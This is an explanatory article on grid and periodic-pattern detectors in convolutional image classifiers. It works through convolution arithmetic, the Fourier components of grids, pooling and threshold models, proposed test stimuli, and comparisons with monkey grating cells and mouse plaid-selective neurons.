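# Grid-like and periodic feature detectors in convolutional image classifiers

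## What is a grid detector in an image classifier?

A grid detector is a component of an image-recognition network that gives a strong output when its part of the image contains a pattern repeating in two directions, such as wire mesh, floor tiles, a chequered cloth or a honeycomb. These networks are convolutional neural networks trained to name the main object in a photograph. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network names objects correctly, and some of its intermediate outputs come to respond to meshes and lattices even though it isn't specifically trained to detect grids. Grid detectors are different from the grid cells that mammals use for navigation, which are neurons that fire when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced places, whatever pattern it sees.

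### Convolution, by a small example

A convolutional network passes an image through layers, most of which repeat the same few operations. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, list them: convolution with a set of learned filters, a function that sets negative values to zero and, in some layers only, pooling and a normalising step. A toy image can illustrate all of these except the normalising step.

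Take a grey image eight pixels wide and eight high, with 0 for dark and 1 for light, in which every row reads

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

These are vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels. Take also a filter, which is a small square of weights: here 3×3, with every row reading −1 0 +1. Convolution lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight that covers it, and adds the products. The left column contributes 0 and the right column 3, so the sum is 3. The filter then moves one pixel to the right and the sum starts afresh. The length of that step is the stride, in this case 1. Every row of positions gives

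3 3 −3 −3 3 3

with positive values where the image goes from dark to light and negative values where it goes from light to dark. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, computes max(x, 0) and so turns the row into 3 3 0 0 3 3. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block and moves on with stride 2, which leaves 3 0 3. On horizontal stripes the same filter gives 0 everywhere, because its left and right columns always cancel.

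The array of outputs from one filter is called a channel, or feature map. A unit is a channel's output at one position. Real layers have many filters, and each filter beyond the first layer takes input from all the channels in the previous layer, so its weights can combine, for example, a vertical-edge channel with a horizontal-edge channel.

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect it. Each pooled unit in the example draws on a 2×2 block of neighbouring filter positions, which together cover 4×4 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a general formula for longer stacks of layers. The width of the receptive field is 1 plus, for each layer, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the width of that layer's filter or pooling window. For the example, this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If a network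 splits into parallel paths that stay aligned, the path with the largest receptive field determines the width.

The stripes also have a phase, which is their position within the receptive field. A pattern that repeats every four pixels has four possible positions. Before pooling, the top left unit responds at two of them and gives 0 at the other two. After pooling, it responds at three. This brings it closer to phase invariance, which means having nearly the same response at all four positions.

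Nearly all the evidence on grid units comes from four networks. All four were trained on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1000 classes.

- AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has five convolutional layers and 60 million weights, and starts with large 11×11 filters at stride 4.
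- Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built VGG-19 from 16 convolutional layers of 3×3 filters at stride 1, with five pooling steps among them and three fully connected layers (in which every unit takes input from every unit below) at the end.
- InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is the 22-layer network of Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*; its modules run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel and join the resulting channels, and researchers have since sorted the units of its first five layers into families by hand.
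- ResNet-50 comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, and its blocks of three convolutional layers (1×1, 3×3, 1×1) each add their result to the block's own input, which a shortcut connection carries past them.

The best-studied grid unit is in VGG-19's conv3_1, the first convolutional layer after the second pooling step. By the formula above, its receptive field is 24×24 pixels in a 224×224 image, or a little over one per cent of the area. If a grid's lines are 12 pixels apart, the receptive field always contains two of them in each direction. If they are 24 pixels or more apart, it never contains more than one crossing, so no unit in this layer could distinguish the grid from a plus sign.

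### Grids as sums of stripes

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes that repeats in one direction. In its simplest form the brightness follows a sine wave:

brightness at (x, y) = cos(2π(ux + vy) + φ)

The vector (u, v) is perpendicular to the stripes, so it sets their orientation. Its length, √(u² + v²), is the spatial frequency, and the spacing between stripes is one divided by that frequency. The phase is φ. Vision scientists usually measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, as Sinauer's *Gabor Patches* explains. A network has no viewing distance, so cycles per pixel is the natural unit.

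Fourier analysis breaks any repeating pattern, even one with sharp edges, into a sum of gratings. The first layer of a trained network typically contains many Gabor filters, which are small filters of alternating light and dark bands that each respond to one orientation, spacing and phase. The gratings in a pattern are therefore a rough guide to which of these filters it will activate.

In the simplest case, a square grid of lines, the strongest components are one vertical and one horizontal grating, both with the spacing of the grid. Weaker gratings at whole multiples of their frequency sharpen the lines. The grid also has diagonal components, because its crossings are as bright as the rest of its lines. Simply adding two sets of stripes would make the crossings lighter or darker. For lines two pixels wide that repeat every eight pixels, the lowest-frequency diagonal components have about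 0.3 times the amplitude of the two main gratings.

A hexagonal lattice is the sum of three gratings with equal spacing and orientations 60 degrees apart. When their bright stripes all meet at the same points, the sum is an array of bright spots, each with six neighbours at 1.15 times the grating spacing. Reversing light and dark gives a honeycomb of dark cells with bright walls. In a square grid, which sums two gratings, changing the phase of either one only shifts the pattern. With three gratings, shifting the pattern can compensate for changes in two of the phases, but the remaining phase determines whether the pattern is spots, honeycomb or something in between.

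The checkerboard is where intuition tends to go wrong. Its edges run horizontally and vertically, so one might expect it to share its components with the square grid. Let the squares be upright with side a, and give light squares the value +1 and dark ones −1. The board is then the product of two square waves, one in x and one in y, each with period 2a. The leading term of each square wave is a sine, 4/π times sin(πx/a) or sin(πy/a), so the leading term of the board is

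(16/π²) · sin(πx/a) · sin(πy/a) = (8/π²) · [cos(π(x − y)/a) − cos(π(x + y)/a)]

The right-hand side consists of two diagonal gratings. Each has frequency 1/(2a) along x and 1/(2a) along y, which combine to √2/(2a) = 1/(√2·a) cycles per pixel. Squares four pixels wide therefore give diagonal stripes about 5.7 pixels apart. The board has no purely vertical or horizontal component, because every term in the expansion varies in both directions. Averaging the board down any column over two squares shows this directly, since light and dark cancel to an even grey.

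A detector for upright line grids needs input from horizontal and vertical stripe filters, while a detector for upright chequered patterns needs input from diagonal ones. This holds for filters large enough to cover a light and a dark square. A 3×3 filter on a board with big squares detects only the local edge, so later layers have to distinguish the patterns. When the board is rotated by 45 degrees, its strongest components are horizontal and vertical, exactly like those of a line grid with spacing √2·a, and a unit that uses only those components could not tell the two apart.

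### Three claims about a unit

"This unit detects grids" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much evidence they need.

In the weakest sense, a grid detector is a unit that responds to grids, but many units do that without deserving the name. The vertical-edge filter from the example responds to a grid of light lines one pixel wide and four pixels apart. Where the filter's right-hand column lies on a vertical line, its output is 3, or 2 if a horizontal line also crosses its patch. Vertical lines alone give 3, so the horizontal lines never increase this response and sometimes reduce it.

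A stronger claim is that the unit responds more to the grid than to any of the gratings that compose it. From here on, "grid unit" means a unit that does this. The test has to compare images at equal contrast, because adding two gratings together makes an image with more contrast than either alone. Suppose a filter gives 1.0 to a vertical grating and 0.2 to a horizontal one, and adds its responses. It gives 1.2 to the sum of the gratings, which looks like a preference for the grid. But if the sum is scaled down to the contrast of a single grating, the response falls to 0.85, which is less than the response to the vertical grating alone.

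A still stronger claim is that the unit requires repetition, so that a single crossing is not enough. Consider a 3×3 filter with +1 along its middle row and middle column and −1 in the four corners. It gives 5 when centred on a crossing in the same grid and 3 for a single vertical or horizontal line through its centre, and its response to the crossing is still larger when contrast is equal. It is therefore a grid unit by the comparison with stripes. But it also gives 5 for a lone plus sign, so "cross detector" would describe it better. To show that a unit needs repetition, an experimenter has to erase all but one of the crossings and see the response drop.

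Repetition in an image that a program has optimised to make a whole channel respond strongly does not show that the channel detects repetition. A channel applies the same filter at every position, so the optimised image will repeat whatever the filter responds to. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* makes this point about an early layer of InceptionV1, where the channel images show a tiling of small receptive fields. For example, an image of a hundred crosses may come from a channel that detects single crosses.

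Zeiler and Fergus found an early example of such units in an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet. For each of a random selection of channels, they identified the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs. They traced each activation back to the pixels by setting all others in the layer to zero and running the layers in reverse, using a record of which position had the largest value at each pooling step. The results for one channel in layer 3 showed mesh patterns, which they cited as an example of the textures this layer captures, whereas layer 2 captures corners and edge combinations and layer 4 captures dog faces and birds' legs.

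This evidence supports only the weakest claim. The reconstructions start from photographs that already excite the channel, and each resembles a piece of its photograph, so they don't show how the channel would respond to plain stripes or a single crossing. Zeiler and Fergus checked their method by sliding a grey square over test images and found that activity fell when the square covered the reconstructed structure, but they did this for channels in layer 5, not for the mesh channel.

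The conv3_1 unit in VGG-19 is a better candidate for a grid detector. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) synthesised sets of images that all drive a single unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. For this unit, in channel 13, the images show a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. The spacing and colour of the lines matter, but their position and orientation apparently do not. Because the search targeted one unit and not a whole channel, the tiling problem does not arise. The search also held the images' overall contrast fixed and could have produced plain stripes, so the grids are some indirect evidence that the unit responds more to grids than to their components. But Cadena and colleagues never showed the unit the component gratings alone or a single crossing,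 and whether it requires repetition is untested. The unit's apparent indifference to orientation is also hard to explain with the simplest account of a grid detector, which combines one vertical and one horizontal stripe filter, because that combination would detect an upright grid but miss the same grid turned by 45 degrees.

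## How can a network build a grid detector from edge filters?

To detect grids wherever their lines fall, a unit has to respond to stripes at any phase, and respond more when stripes run in two directions than when they run in one. A single Gabor filter can't do either, but a few layers of convolution and ReLU can do both. Researchers have read InceptionV1's weights to trace how it becomes tolerant of phase. But none of the published circuits discussed below belongs to a grid unit, so the account of how two directions combine is an illustrative model.

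### Responding to stripes at any phase

Two kinds of cell in the mammalian visual cortex differ in their sensitivity to phase. A simple cell behaves roughly like a Gabor filter followed by a ReLU. A complex cell also prefers one orientation and spacing, but it responds at any phase. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered complex cells in cats in the early 1960s, proposed that each one pools the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases.

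The effect of pooling is easy to calculate. Let a Gabor filter give cos φ to a grating of its preferred orientation and spacing, where φ is the grating's phase relative to the filter. After a ReLU the output is

max(0, cos φ)

which is zero for half of all phases. A filter with every weight reversed in sign covers the other half, and the two outputs add up to |cos φ|. This still falls to zero at 90 and 270 degrees, where light and dark cancel within each band of the filter. Another such pair, a quarter of a period along, fills these gaps. The sum of all four outputs is

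|cos φ| + |sin φ|

which is 1 when the grating lines up with one of the filters and 1.41 when it falls halfway between two. The response therefore never drops below 71 per cent of its peak. With eight filters 45 degrees apart, it never drops below 92 per cent. Cadena and colleagues simulated a pooling model of this kind, whose response stayed above 80 per cent of its peak at every phase.

The energy model, the other standard account of complex cells, removes the remaining ripple by squaring. It adds the squared outputs of two Gabor filters, without ReLUs, that are 90 degrees apart in phase. The sum is the same at every phase because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. ReLU networks have no squaring step, so pooling is the more natural model for them.

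InceptionV1 pools in this way across its first two convolutional layers. Most units in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, and the Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. These filters are messier than the first-layer filters of other networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a later version of InceptionV1 has cleaner ones, probably because its designers added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training.

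The next layer, conv2d1, has 1×1 filters, so each unit is a weighted sum of the channels below it at a single position. Some of its units, called complex Gabors, have strong positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark reversed. These units respond to an edge whichever side is dark, even if its position shifts slightly. Researchers call this a union over cases because each filter detects one version of a pattern and the unit that sums them responds to any version.

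The filters in conv2d2 are 3×3, so a unit can combine different orientations at different places. The receptive field is now 19×19 pixels. About a quarter of the units respond best to a single long line. Others respond best to tiny curves or corners, which the network builds from short Gabor segments, or to textures, including hatching.

The hatch units are a plausible first step towards grids. Olah and colleagues remark in passing that hatch detectors "wrap around at 90 degrees", which means that the preferred pattern looks the same after a quarter turn. This is true of a square grid, whereas a single line or a set of parallel stripes has to turn by 180 degrees, so the hatch units probably respond to lines that cross. But a lone plus sign also looks the same after a quarter turn, so the units may not be responding to a grid, and Olah and colleagues don't show the units' weights with the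 remark.

Comparisons with labelled images also hint that detecting a grid takes more than one layer. For each unit of AlexNet, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists the label whose marked regions best overlap the unit's active areas. In the first layer, 13 of the 96 units pass the cut-off for matching a label, and none of them is labelled "grid". In the third layer, at least two units pass with that label. The two layers' results come from AlexNets trained differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

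### Combining two directions

Let V be the response of a phase-tolerant unit that prefers vertical stripes, and H the response of its horizontal counterpart. Both give 1 to a full-strength grating in their own direction and 0 to one in the other direction. A unit in the next layer can add them and subtract a threshold b:

output = ReLU(H + V − b)

With b = 1, a vertical grating gives ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and so does a horizontal one. A grid that contains both at full strength gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

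A fair comparison between the grid and a single grating needs equal contrast. A common measure of contrast is the image's norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences from mean grey. Perpendicular gratings are uncorrelated over whole periods, so the norm of their sum is √2 times the norm of one. Scaling the grid down to match the single grating gives H = V = 0.71 and an output of 0.41. The unit still responds more strongly to the grid, so it counts as a grid unit.

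| Threshold b | One grating | Grid of two full-strength gratings | Grid at the grating's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

With b = 0, the unit responds 41 per cent more to the grid than to stripes of equal norm. Plain stripes still activate it strongly, so bold corduroy could easily produce a larger output than a faint wire mesh. Raising b brings the unit closer to a logical "and". The shape detectors in conv2d2 don't seem to apply a strict "and", since its line, curve and corner units all respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns.

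A high threshold has drawbacks. With b = 1, a grid at 70 per cent of the matched contrast gives 0, while stripes at 150 per cent of the standard contrast give 0.5, more than the matched grid. The threshold also magnifies any ripple left by pooling. Suppose H and V each pool four rectified filters and have a peak of 1, so they vary between 0.71 and 1 as the pattern shifts. The matched grid then gives 0.41 at the best position and 0 at the worst. With eight filters in each direction, the worst position gives 0.31. A strict grid unit therefore needs inputs that are much more phase-tolerant than the unit itself has to be.

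The energy model's perfect phase tolerance doesn't help here. Its output grows with the square of contrast, so the matched grid gives H = V = 0.5. Their sum is 1, the same as for a single grating, so no threshold can separate the two. Pooled ReLUs work because their output is proportional to contrast. An energy model would need to take square roots before adding.

With one more layer, a network could avoid depending on a fixed threshold by computing the smaller of the two responses, since min(H, V) = H − ReLU(H − V). The result is 0.71 for the matched grid and 0 for either grating at any contrast. A network could also combine the two directions before pooling, using one template for each position of the grid. But a grid can shift both horizontally and vertically, so four shifts in each direction would require 16 templates, compared with eight stripe filters if pooling comes first.

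The most similar published model is a toy example by Cadena and colleagues, which detects a top left corner by combining two complex cells. One responds to the corner's horizontal edge and the other to its vertical edge, and each edge can shift a little without reducing the response. The two cells cover different parts of the receptive field, whereas a grid detector requires both edge directions throughout the field.

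VGG-19's dark-grid unit responds more strongly to dark lines on a lighter background than to the reverse, but the simplest version of the model does not. Pooling filters of opposite sign discards this distinction, because swapping light and dark in a grating is the same as shifting it by half a period. A network could preserve it by pooling only one type of filter, with a dark centre and light flanks, over neighbouring positions.

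### Tolerating rotation

To respond to grids at any angle, as the dark-grid unit appears to do, a network could have one unit add up the outputs of several copies of the grid unit, each with its pair of perpendicular directions rotated by a different amount. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so the copies only have to cover 90 degrees. If stripe detectors are available every 22.5 degrees, four copies are enough.

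InceptionV1 does something similar for other patterns. Olah and colleagues show colour-contrast detectors at several orientations feeding a unit that responds to one colour surrounded by another, whatever the rotation. They also show that the arrangement of the inputs matters as much as the inputs themselves. Complex Gabors placed around a centre combine to detect circles if each is perpendicular to the line from the centre, and diverging lines if each is parallel to it.

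To detect grids, a network has to apply the threshold before summing over rotations. A unit that summed the stripe responses from all directions and then applied a single threshold would count as a grid unit, but it would respond even more to a fine texture with no particular direction than to a grid. If an image of fixed norm contains n gratings in different directions, each has strength 1/√n, so their responses add up to √n. The total is 1 for plain stripes, 1.41 for a square grid, 1.73 for a hexagonal lattice and 2.83 for eight directions.

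InceptionV1 may contain a group of units that works like this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in mixed3a, the layer after conv2d2, that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers factorised the weights to find which conv2d2 units supply the fine-pattern signal. That group's response to patterns made from perpendicular cosine gratings rose with spatial frequency and varied little with orientation. The group thus responds to grid-like patterns at many angles, but this test didn't include single gratings, so it doesn't show that the group responds more strongly to grids than to single gratings.

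Two gratings at 45 degrees to each other would distinguish the two designs. With b = 1 and equal norm, a sum of rotated grid units would output zero, because no unit would receive stripes in both of the directions it detects. A unit that adds all directions before its threshold would respond as strongly as it does to a square grid. The optimised images for the dark-grid unit in VGG-19 show clear grids rather than directionless texture, which slightly favours the sum of rotated units.

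### How much of a grid fits in one unit

The receptive field of the dark-grid unit is 24 pixels wide. Starting from a single pixel, it grows by 2 pixels with each of the two 3×3 convolutions before the first pooling step, reaching 5. Pooling over 2×2 blocks adds 1, for a total of 6, and doubles the distance between neighbouring units to 2 pixels. The next two convolutions therefore add 4 pixels each, which makes 14. The second pooling step adds 2, for a total of 16, and doubles the distance to 4 pixels, so the 3×3 filter of conv3_1 adds the last 2 × 4 = 8 pixels.

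The filter's taps, the positions at which it applies its weights, are thus 4 pixels apart. With nine taps and 128 input channels, it has 1152 weights. Each input covers 16×16 pixels. If a grid's lines are 8 pixels apart, two periods fit into each input's patch and three into the whole receptive field. In practice the filter may respond to fewer periods, since Cadena and colleagues found that their optimised images tend to concentrate in the centre of the patch.

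For this grid, neighbouring taps are half a period apart. With phase-sensitive inputs, the taps would carry alternating values, and a filter with alternating weights could detect whether the lines keep their spacing across the patch. For finer grids the taps are too far apart, so the earlier layers, whose taps are 1 or 2 pixels apart, would have to measure the spacing. With fully phase-tolerant inputs, all nine taps carry about the same value wherever the lines fall. The conv3_1 filter can then detect whether stripes of roughly the right spacing and direction fill the patch, but not whether the lines in one part are aligned with those in another.

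Three periods also allow only a rough measurement of spacing. A filter that weights all 24 pixels equally and matches stripes 8 pixels apart still gives about 80 per cent of its peak response to stripes 9 pixels apart, and about half to stripes 10 pixels apart. A grid whose cells get gradually larger across a photograph could therefore activate the same channel at many positions. Only later layers, which combine units from different places, could detect the change.

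Whether the unit needs repeated lines depends on the layers before it. Suppose they contain short filters that each respond to one line. Max pooling over positions keeps only the largest response, so one line gives the same output as three. Summing over positions gives three times the output for three lines as for one, regardless of their spacing. To favour evenly spaced lines, a network needs a filter wide enough to cover several of them, with bands at the right distance. VGG-19's 3×3 first-layer filters are too small to cover several lines 8 pixels apart, so the network would have to build the wider filter by stacking layers.

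### Do newer networks build grids differently?

Many newer networks use depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small filter, or kernel, to each channel, and they mix the channels with 1×1 filters. Each kernel is a single small image of weights, so it is much easier to inspect than the 1152 weights of a conv3_1 unit.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sorted millions of such kernels from networks trained on ImageNet. For each of the two main kernel sizes, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce every kernel to one number. They then labelled by eye the patterns it reconstructed from different values of that number. Ten patterns, none of them a grid, accounted for most kernels: light or dark spots, edge-like and line-like derivatives of these spots, and crosses. In the smallest ConvNeXt V2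 they examined in detail, 97 per cent of the kernels closely matched one of these patterns, but in a ConvMixer only 57 per cent did.

The crosses are the most relevant. In ConvNeXt V2 they become more common with depth, and they account for almost all of the recognised patterns in the last convolutional layer, though they are much rarer in EfficientNet-B4. Babaiee and colleagues approximate them as the sum of a horizontal and a vertical bar:

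exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−y²/2σ²)

This resembles the H + V model, but with only one bar in each direction, so the kernel alone can't detect repetition. The kernel also operates on the output of another channel, which may already represent something more complicated than brightness. Larger kernels don't obviously help. In RepLKNet-XL, which has 27×27 kernels, the patterns that Babaiee and colleagues found occupy only a small area in the centre.

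A grid detector in one of these networks would probably still have to combine simpler parts over several layers. The first layer, which the study left out because it is known to learn Gabor-like filters, could detect the stripes, and the 1×1 filters could combine the two directions. An occasional kernel could also be grid-shaped, since about 180 of the 6624 kernels in that ConvNeXt V2 match none of the patterns well. Babaiee and colleagues studied the kernels' weights, not the images that activate the units, so whether these newer networks contain grid units is still an open question.

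## Which patterns make these units respond?

Cadena and colleagues used just six images to infer which patterns activate the dark-grid unit in VGG-19's conv3_1. The grids vary in position, angle and background colour, but not in spacing or line colour. The search rewarded images for differing from one another, so the unit's response probably depends on spacing, which stayed the same.

The six images don't show how much a change in position, angle or background colour alone lowers the unit's response, because all three change together. The responses had to average at least 90 per cent of the unit's maximum, but one could be as low as 65 per cent if the other five were at 95. Six images also can't cover every combination of position and angle, because a grid with lines 8 pixels apart has 64 whole-pixel positions at each angle. A proper measurement would use drawn patterns and change one property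 at a time.

### Tuning curves from drawn images

Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as its orientation. Researchers have also plotted them for two families of units in InceptionV1.

To test the curve detectors in mixed3b, the layer after mixed3a, the researchers drew simple arcs and varied their orientation and curvature. Some drawings raised a unit's output to 24 standard deviations above its average over ordinary images. To check that the units weren't responding to any line with the right orientation, the researchers replaced the arcs with angles. The units responded more weakly to these, though the response grew as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes to an arc sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations, so no single drawing is a reliable sample of a unit's behaviour.

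*High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested the other family with images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the orientation of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

Drawn stimuli are useful because photographs can make it hard to tell which pattern a unit responds to. The ImageNet crops that most strongly excite one of these units all show a fine texture next to a smoother area. They include the latticework of a microphone, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, a hummingbird's head feathers, and the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen. Someone who saw only the first two might call the unit a mesh detector.

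A grid can vary in spacing, orientation, line width, contrast and phase in each of two directions, which gives it more properties to test than an arc. Tests with grids also need controls, such as single gratings, which were missing from the test of InceptionV1's fine-pattern group.

### A test for grid units

A fuller test for the dark-grid unit could use patches of 24×24 pixels, which exactly fill its receptive field. The reference pattern would be a grid of dark lines, 2 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. The experimenter would compare the unit's response to this grid with its responses to simpler or altered patterns, all with the same average brightness and norm.

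Matching the norms changes the drawings a good deal, because a single bar covers far fewer pixels than a grid. If a fraction p of the patch is dark and the dark pixels differ from the background by d, the norm is proportional to

d · √(p(1 − p))

The grid covers 7/16 of the patch and a single bar covers 1/12, so the bar needs 1.79 times the contrast to match it. If the average brightness is mid-grey, the grid's lines can differ from the background by at most about 30 per cent of the full brightness range, because beyond that the matching bar would have to be darker than black.

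| Pattern | Contrast at equal norm (grid = 1) | What a clearly weaker response than to the grid would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Single bar | 1.79 | One line is not enough |
| Single crossing | 1.35 | Repetition matters |
| Grating | 1.15 | The second direction matters |
| Checkerboard | 0.99 | Thin dark lines matter, not just two perpendicular gratings |
| Hexagonal lattice | depends on the drawing | The directions have to be perpendicular |
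| Grid with displaced lines | 1.00 | Even spacing matters |

The checkerboard and the lattice are fair comparisons only if their component gratings have the same 8-pixel spacing as the grid's. The checkerboard needs squares 5.7 pixels wide, turned by 45 degrees to line up with an upright grid. The lattice needs three gratings, each with 8-pixel spacing, which put neighbouring spots about 9.2 pixels apart.

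The hexagonal lattice can also distinguish the two designs for rotation tolerance described earlier. At equal norm, a unit that sums all directions before its threshold would respond more strongly to the lattice than to the square grid. A sum of rotated grid units with a strict threshold would ideally not respond to the lattice, because no two of the lattice's directions are perpendicular. Real stripe detectors respond to a range of angles, so the difference would be less clear in practice.

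The simplest way to make the spacing uneven is to move the middle line of the three running in each direction. Moving it by 2 pixels, a quarter of a period, reduces the 8-pixel component to 75 per cent of its original strength, and moving it by 4 pixels reduces it to 33 per cent. The response of a filter tuned to that spacing should fall roughly in proportion, while a unit that responds only to the number of lines should lose very little. Random displacements would show whether the result depends on this particular arrangement.

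The experimenter would repeat all of this at several spacings, orientations, phases and contrasts. At a spacing of 8 pixels, 64 positions, 12 orientations and 5 contrasts make 3840 grids, which a network can process quickly. The same set gives tuning curves for each property, and the ratio of the worst response to the best over all positions measures phase invariance. The unit's response seems to depend on the colour of the lines but not of the background, so the experimenter should vary the two colours separately.

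A drawn grid that excites the unit well above its usual level on patches of natural images would be enough to show that the unit responds to grids. The drawn grids can also be compared with the optimised images. Cadena and colleagues set the norm of the optimised images to half the average for natural patches, so grids drawn at that norm are directly comparable. If the best drawn grid excited the unit almost as much as the optimised images do, plain lines would explain most of the response. If it excited the unit only a fifth as much, the optimised images would have to contain something else that excites the unit.

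A unit counts as a grid detector only if it responds more strongly to the grid than to either of the grid's component gratings, with all patterns at equal norm and each placed where the unit responds to it most. The difference should also hold across contrasts. Gratings at other spacings are worth testing too, since the unit could be a stripe detector that prefers a different spacing from the one in the grid.

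A unit can respond less to a single crossing than to a grid without requiring repetition. A linear filter shaped exactly like the grid, with no threshold, gives a grating 65 per cent of its response to the grid, a single crossing 49 per cent and a single bar 34 per cent, when the patterns have equal norm and lie on the filter's lines. So a unit that responds half as strongly to a crossing as to a grid prefers repetition but doesn't require it. To show that a unit requires repetition, an experimenter needs to find a response near zero to a crossing at every position, even with its lines drawn 35 per cent bolder to equalise the norm, and a response that rises as lines are added.

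Recordings from mice suggest that neurons' responses to gratings poorly predict their responses to grids. *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* reports recordings from 4088 neurons in eight anaesthetised mice, which saw four drifting gratings and four plaids, each plaid made of two perpendicular gratings. Of the 877 neurons selective enough to analyse, most responded strongly to both kinds of pattern, but some responded only to gratings and some only to plaids. Neurons with similar responses to the gratings could respond very differently to the plaids. Because the patterns moved, the plaid-only neurons aren't exact counterparts of grid units, but they show that some neurons respond to a combination of gratings without responding to the individual gratings.

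### Cells that require repetition

In 1992 Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Max Dürsteler described neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys that respond strongly to gratings but barely to isolated bars. These grating cells make up about 4 per cent of the cells in the first visual area, V1, and 1.6 per cent in the next, V2, according to *A Computational Model of Monkey Grating Cells for Oriented Repetitive Alternating Patterns* (Lourens, Nakadai and colleagues, 2001). A typical cell starts to respond when the grating has between two and about six bars. Its response then grows with each added bar until it levels off at between four and fourteen bars.

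The experiments included several of the controls that a grid test needs. Displacing every other bar by a fraction of a period weakened the response. The cells did not respond to a checkerboard whose columns ran in their preferred direction, but they responded when it was rotated so that its diagonals ran in that direction, as expected from its Fourier components.

A linear filter followed by a ReLU can't respond to a grating without also responding to at least one of its bars alone. The filter's response to the grating is the sum of its responses to the bars, so if the sum is positive, at least one of those responses must be positive too. Subtracting a threshold can remove the response to a single bar, but then the unit can't distinguish more bars from higher contrast, since one bold bar can contribute as much as three faint ones. Grating cells seem to avoid this problem. The most sensitive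 of them start to respond at 1 per cent contrast and level off at 3 per cent, so contrast makes little difference across most of the range.

Petkov and Kruizinga (1997), in *Computational models of visual neurons*, proposed a model that compares the bars with each other rather than with a fixed threshold. The model divides a line, three periods long and perpendicular to the bars, into six half-period intervals. It records the strongest simple-cell response in each interval, alternating between cells that detect light bars and cells that detect dark ones. A subunit outputs 1 if all six values are at least 90 per cent of the largest, and 0 otherwise. The model then sums the subunits over a wider area, which makes the result insensitive to phase.

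A single bar fails the test at any contrast because it produces little response in some of the intervals. In simulations, the model responded to gratings of both low and high contrast, but not to single bars, edges or gratings with disturbed spacing. It also reproduced the checkerboard results. On an image with both texture and object outlines, it detected only the texture, while a model of complex cells detected both.

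Lourens and colleagues object that this model also responds to some spacings far from its preferred one, and that it switches between no response and a full response, while the recorded cells' responses change gradually. Their alternative averages complex-cell responses along a line and reduces the output when those responses are uneven. It fits the measured spacing preferences better but is less tolerant of checks than the real cells.

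They also tested their model on 338 photographs of textures from three collections. It responded to 5 of 61 images in one collection and 32 of 111 in another. In the third, it responded only to buildings, fabrics and tiles, and to about half of the images in those categories. Strict repetition therefore seems uncommon even among textures, and mostly man-made. The model is of monkey cells, but the result suggests that an equally selective network unit would not respond to most photographs.

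Grating cells need stripes in only one direction, so a cell can require repetition without being a grid unit. The cross-shaped filter described earlier prefers a crossing to either line alone but needs no repetition. A network could get both properties by combining two perpendicular grating detectors with a threshold. Conv3_1 would have little room for this, because its receptive field could fit the seven or eight periods at which the median grating cell's response levels off only if the lines were about 3 pixels apart.

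### How well can a network learn to detect repetition?

Controlled patterns can also show how faint a repeated texture can be before a network misses it. Reith and Wandell (2019) tested this in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*. They simulated a camera whose pixels each capture about 300 photons, with the usual random variation in photon counts. For every pattern and contrast, they trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights to decide whether the pattern was present.

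The network was compared with an ideal observer, a calculation that uses the exact pattern and the statistics of the noise to make the best possible use of each image. It was also compared with a linear support vector machine, a simpler method that learns one weight for each pixel. The measure was contrast sensitivity, which is one divided by the contrast needed to reach a fixed accuracy of about 75%.

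The textures came from cellular automata, which are simple rules that generate each row of pixels from the row before. Four of the rules produce repetitive patterns. For one of them, rule 3, the ideal observer's sensitivity was about 1213, compared with 861 for ResNet-18 and 438 for the support vector machine. For rule 57, the values were 824, 689 and 298. ResNet-18 fell short of the ideal by 18 per cent on average over the four repetitive textures, but by only 3 per cent on plain gratings.

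Irregular textures were much harder for ResNet-18 to detect. On four rules whose patterns never become repetitive, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as ResNet-18, which did no better than the support vector machine. Scrambling the pixels of a grating had a similar effect. Reith and Wandell suggest that repetition suits a convolutional network because the same small filters can describe the pattern everywhere. The advantage varies by network, and VGG-16 and AlexNet detected even the repetitive textures poorly compared with the ideal observer.

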